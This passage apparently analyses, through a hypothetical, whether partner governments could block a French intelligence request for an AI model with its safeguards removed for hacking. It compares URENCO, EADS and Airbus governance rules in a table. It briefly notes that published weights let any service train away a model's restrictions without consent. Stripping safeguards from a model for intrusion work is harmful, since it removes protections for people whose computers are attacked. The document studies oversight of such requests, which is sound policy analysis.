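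Under the old EADS pact, with the Netherlands in Spain's position, managers could accept the order without a German vote, because its price is small and projects below 350 million euros did not have to go to the board. If the company did bring it to the board as an ordinary matter, six of the eleven directors could approve it, and the two German directors could not block it alone. They would have a veto only if the founders had listed such models among the most important decisions, as they did for French missiles. The Dutch director would have no veto in either case. The pact's remedy for deadlock, a shareholder vote, would be useless because the company could hardly ask its public shareholders to vote on a secret intelligence tool.

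The request would be easiest to fulfil under the rules Airbus adopted in 2013. The company would probably give the work to its French national defence company, whose outside directors need the French government's consent. Germany would have a similar right only over the German defence company, and the Netherlands would have none. The French government could not order the managers to accept, but as a valued customer it would have a reasonable chance of persuading them.

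| Rules | Can Germany stop the model? | Can the Netherlands? | Who is likely to know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| URENCO | It can refuse the weights, but perhaps not use over a network | The same as Germany | The three governments, but not their parliaments |
| EADS, 2007–2012 | Only if the founders listed such models as major decisions | No | Managers, and the board if they consult it |
| Airbus since 2013 | No | No | Managers and the French defence company's directors |
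| URENCO, with consent for removing safeguards | Yes | Yes | The three governments, and parliaments if they have cleared members |

If the developer published its weights, as EFAI may do with most of its models, the French service could download them and train away the restrictions itself, without a vote by the partners. Any other country's service could do the same. The partners' consent would therefore matter only before publication.

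Germany and the Netherlands might not want to block the request. Their own services could ask for the same model, and the three governments could agree to approve each other's versions. Even the strengthened URENCO rule would then allow all three. An auditor might learn of the deal and tell the parliaments, but if the parliaments accepted it, people in the countries whose computers the services broke into would still have no say.
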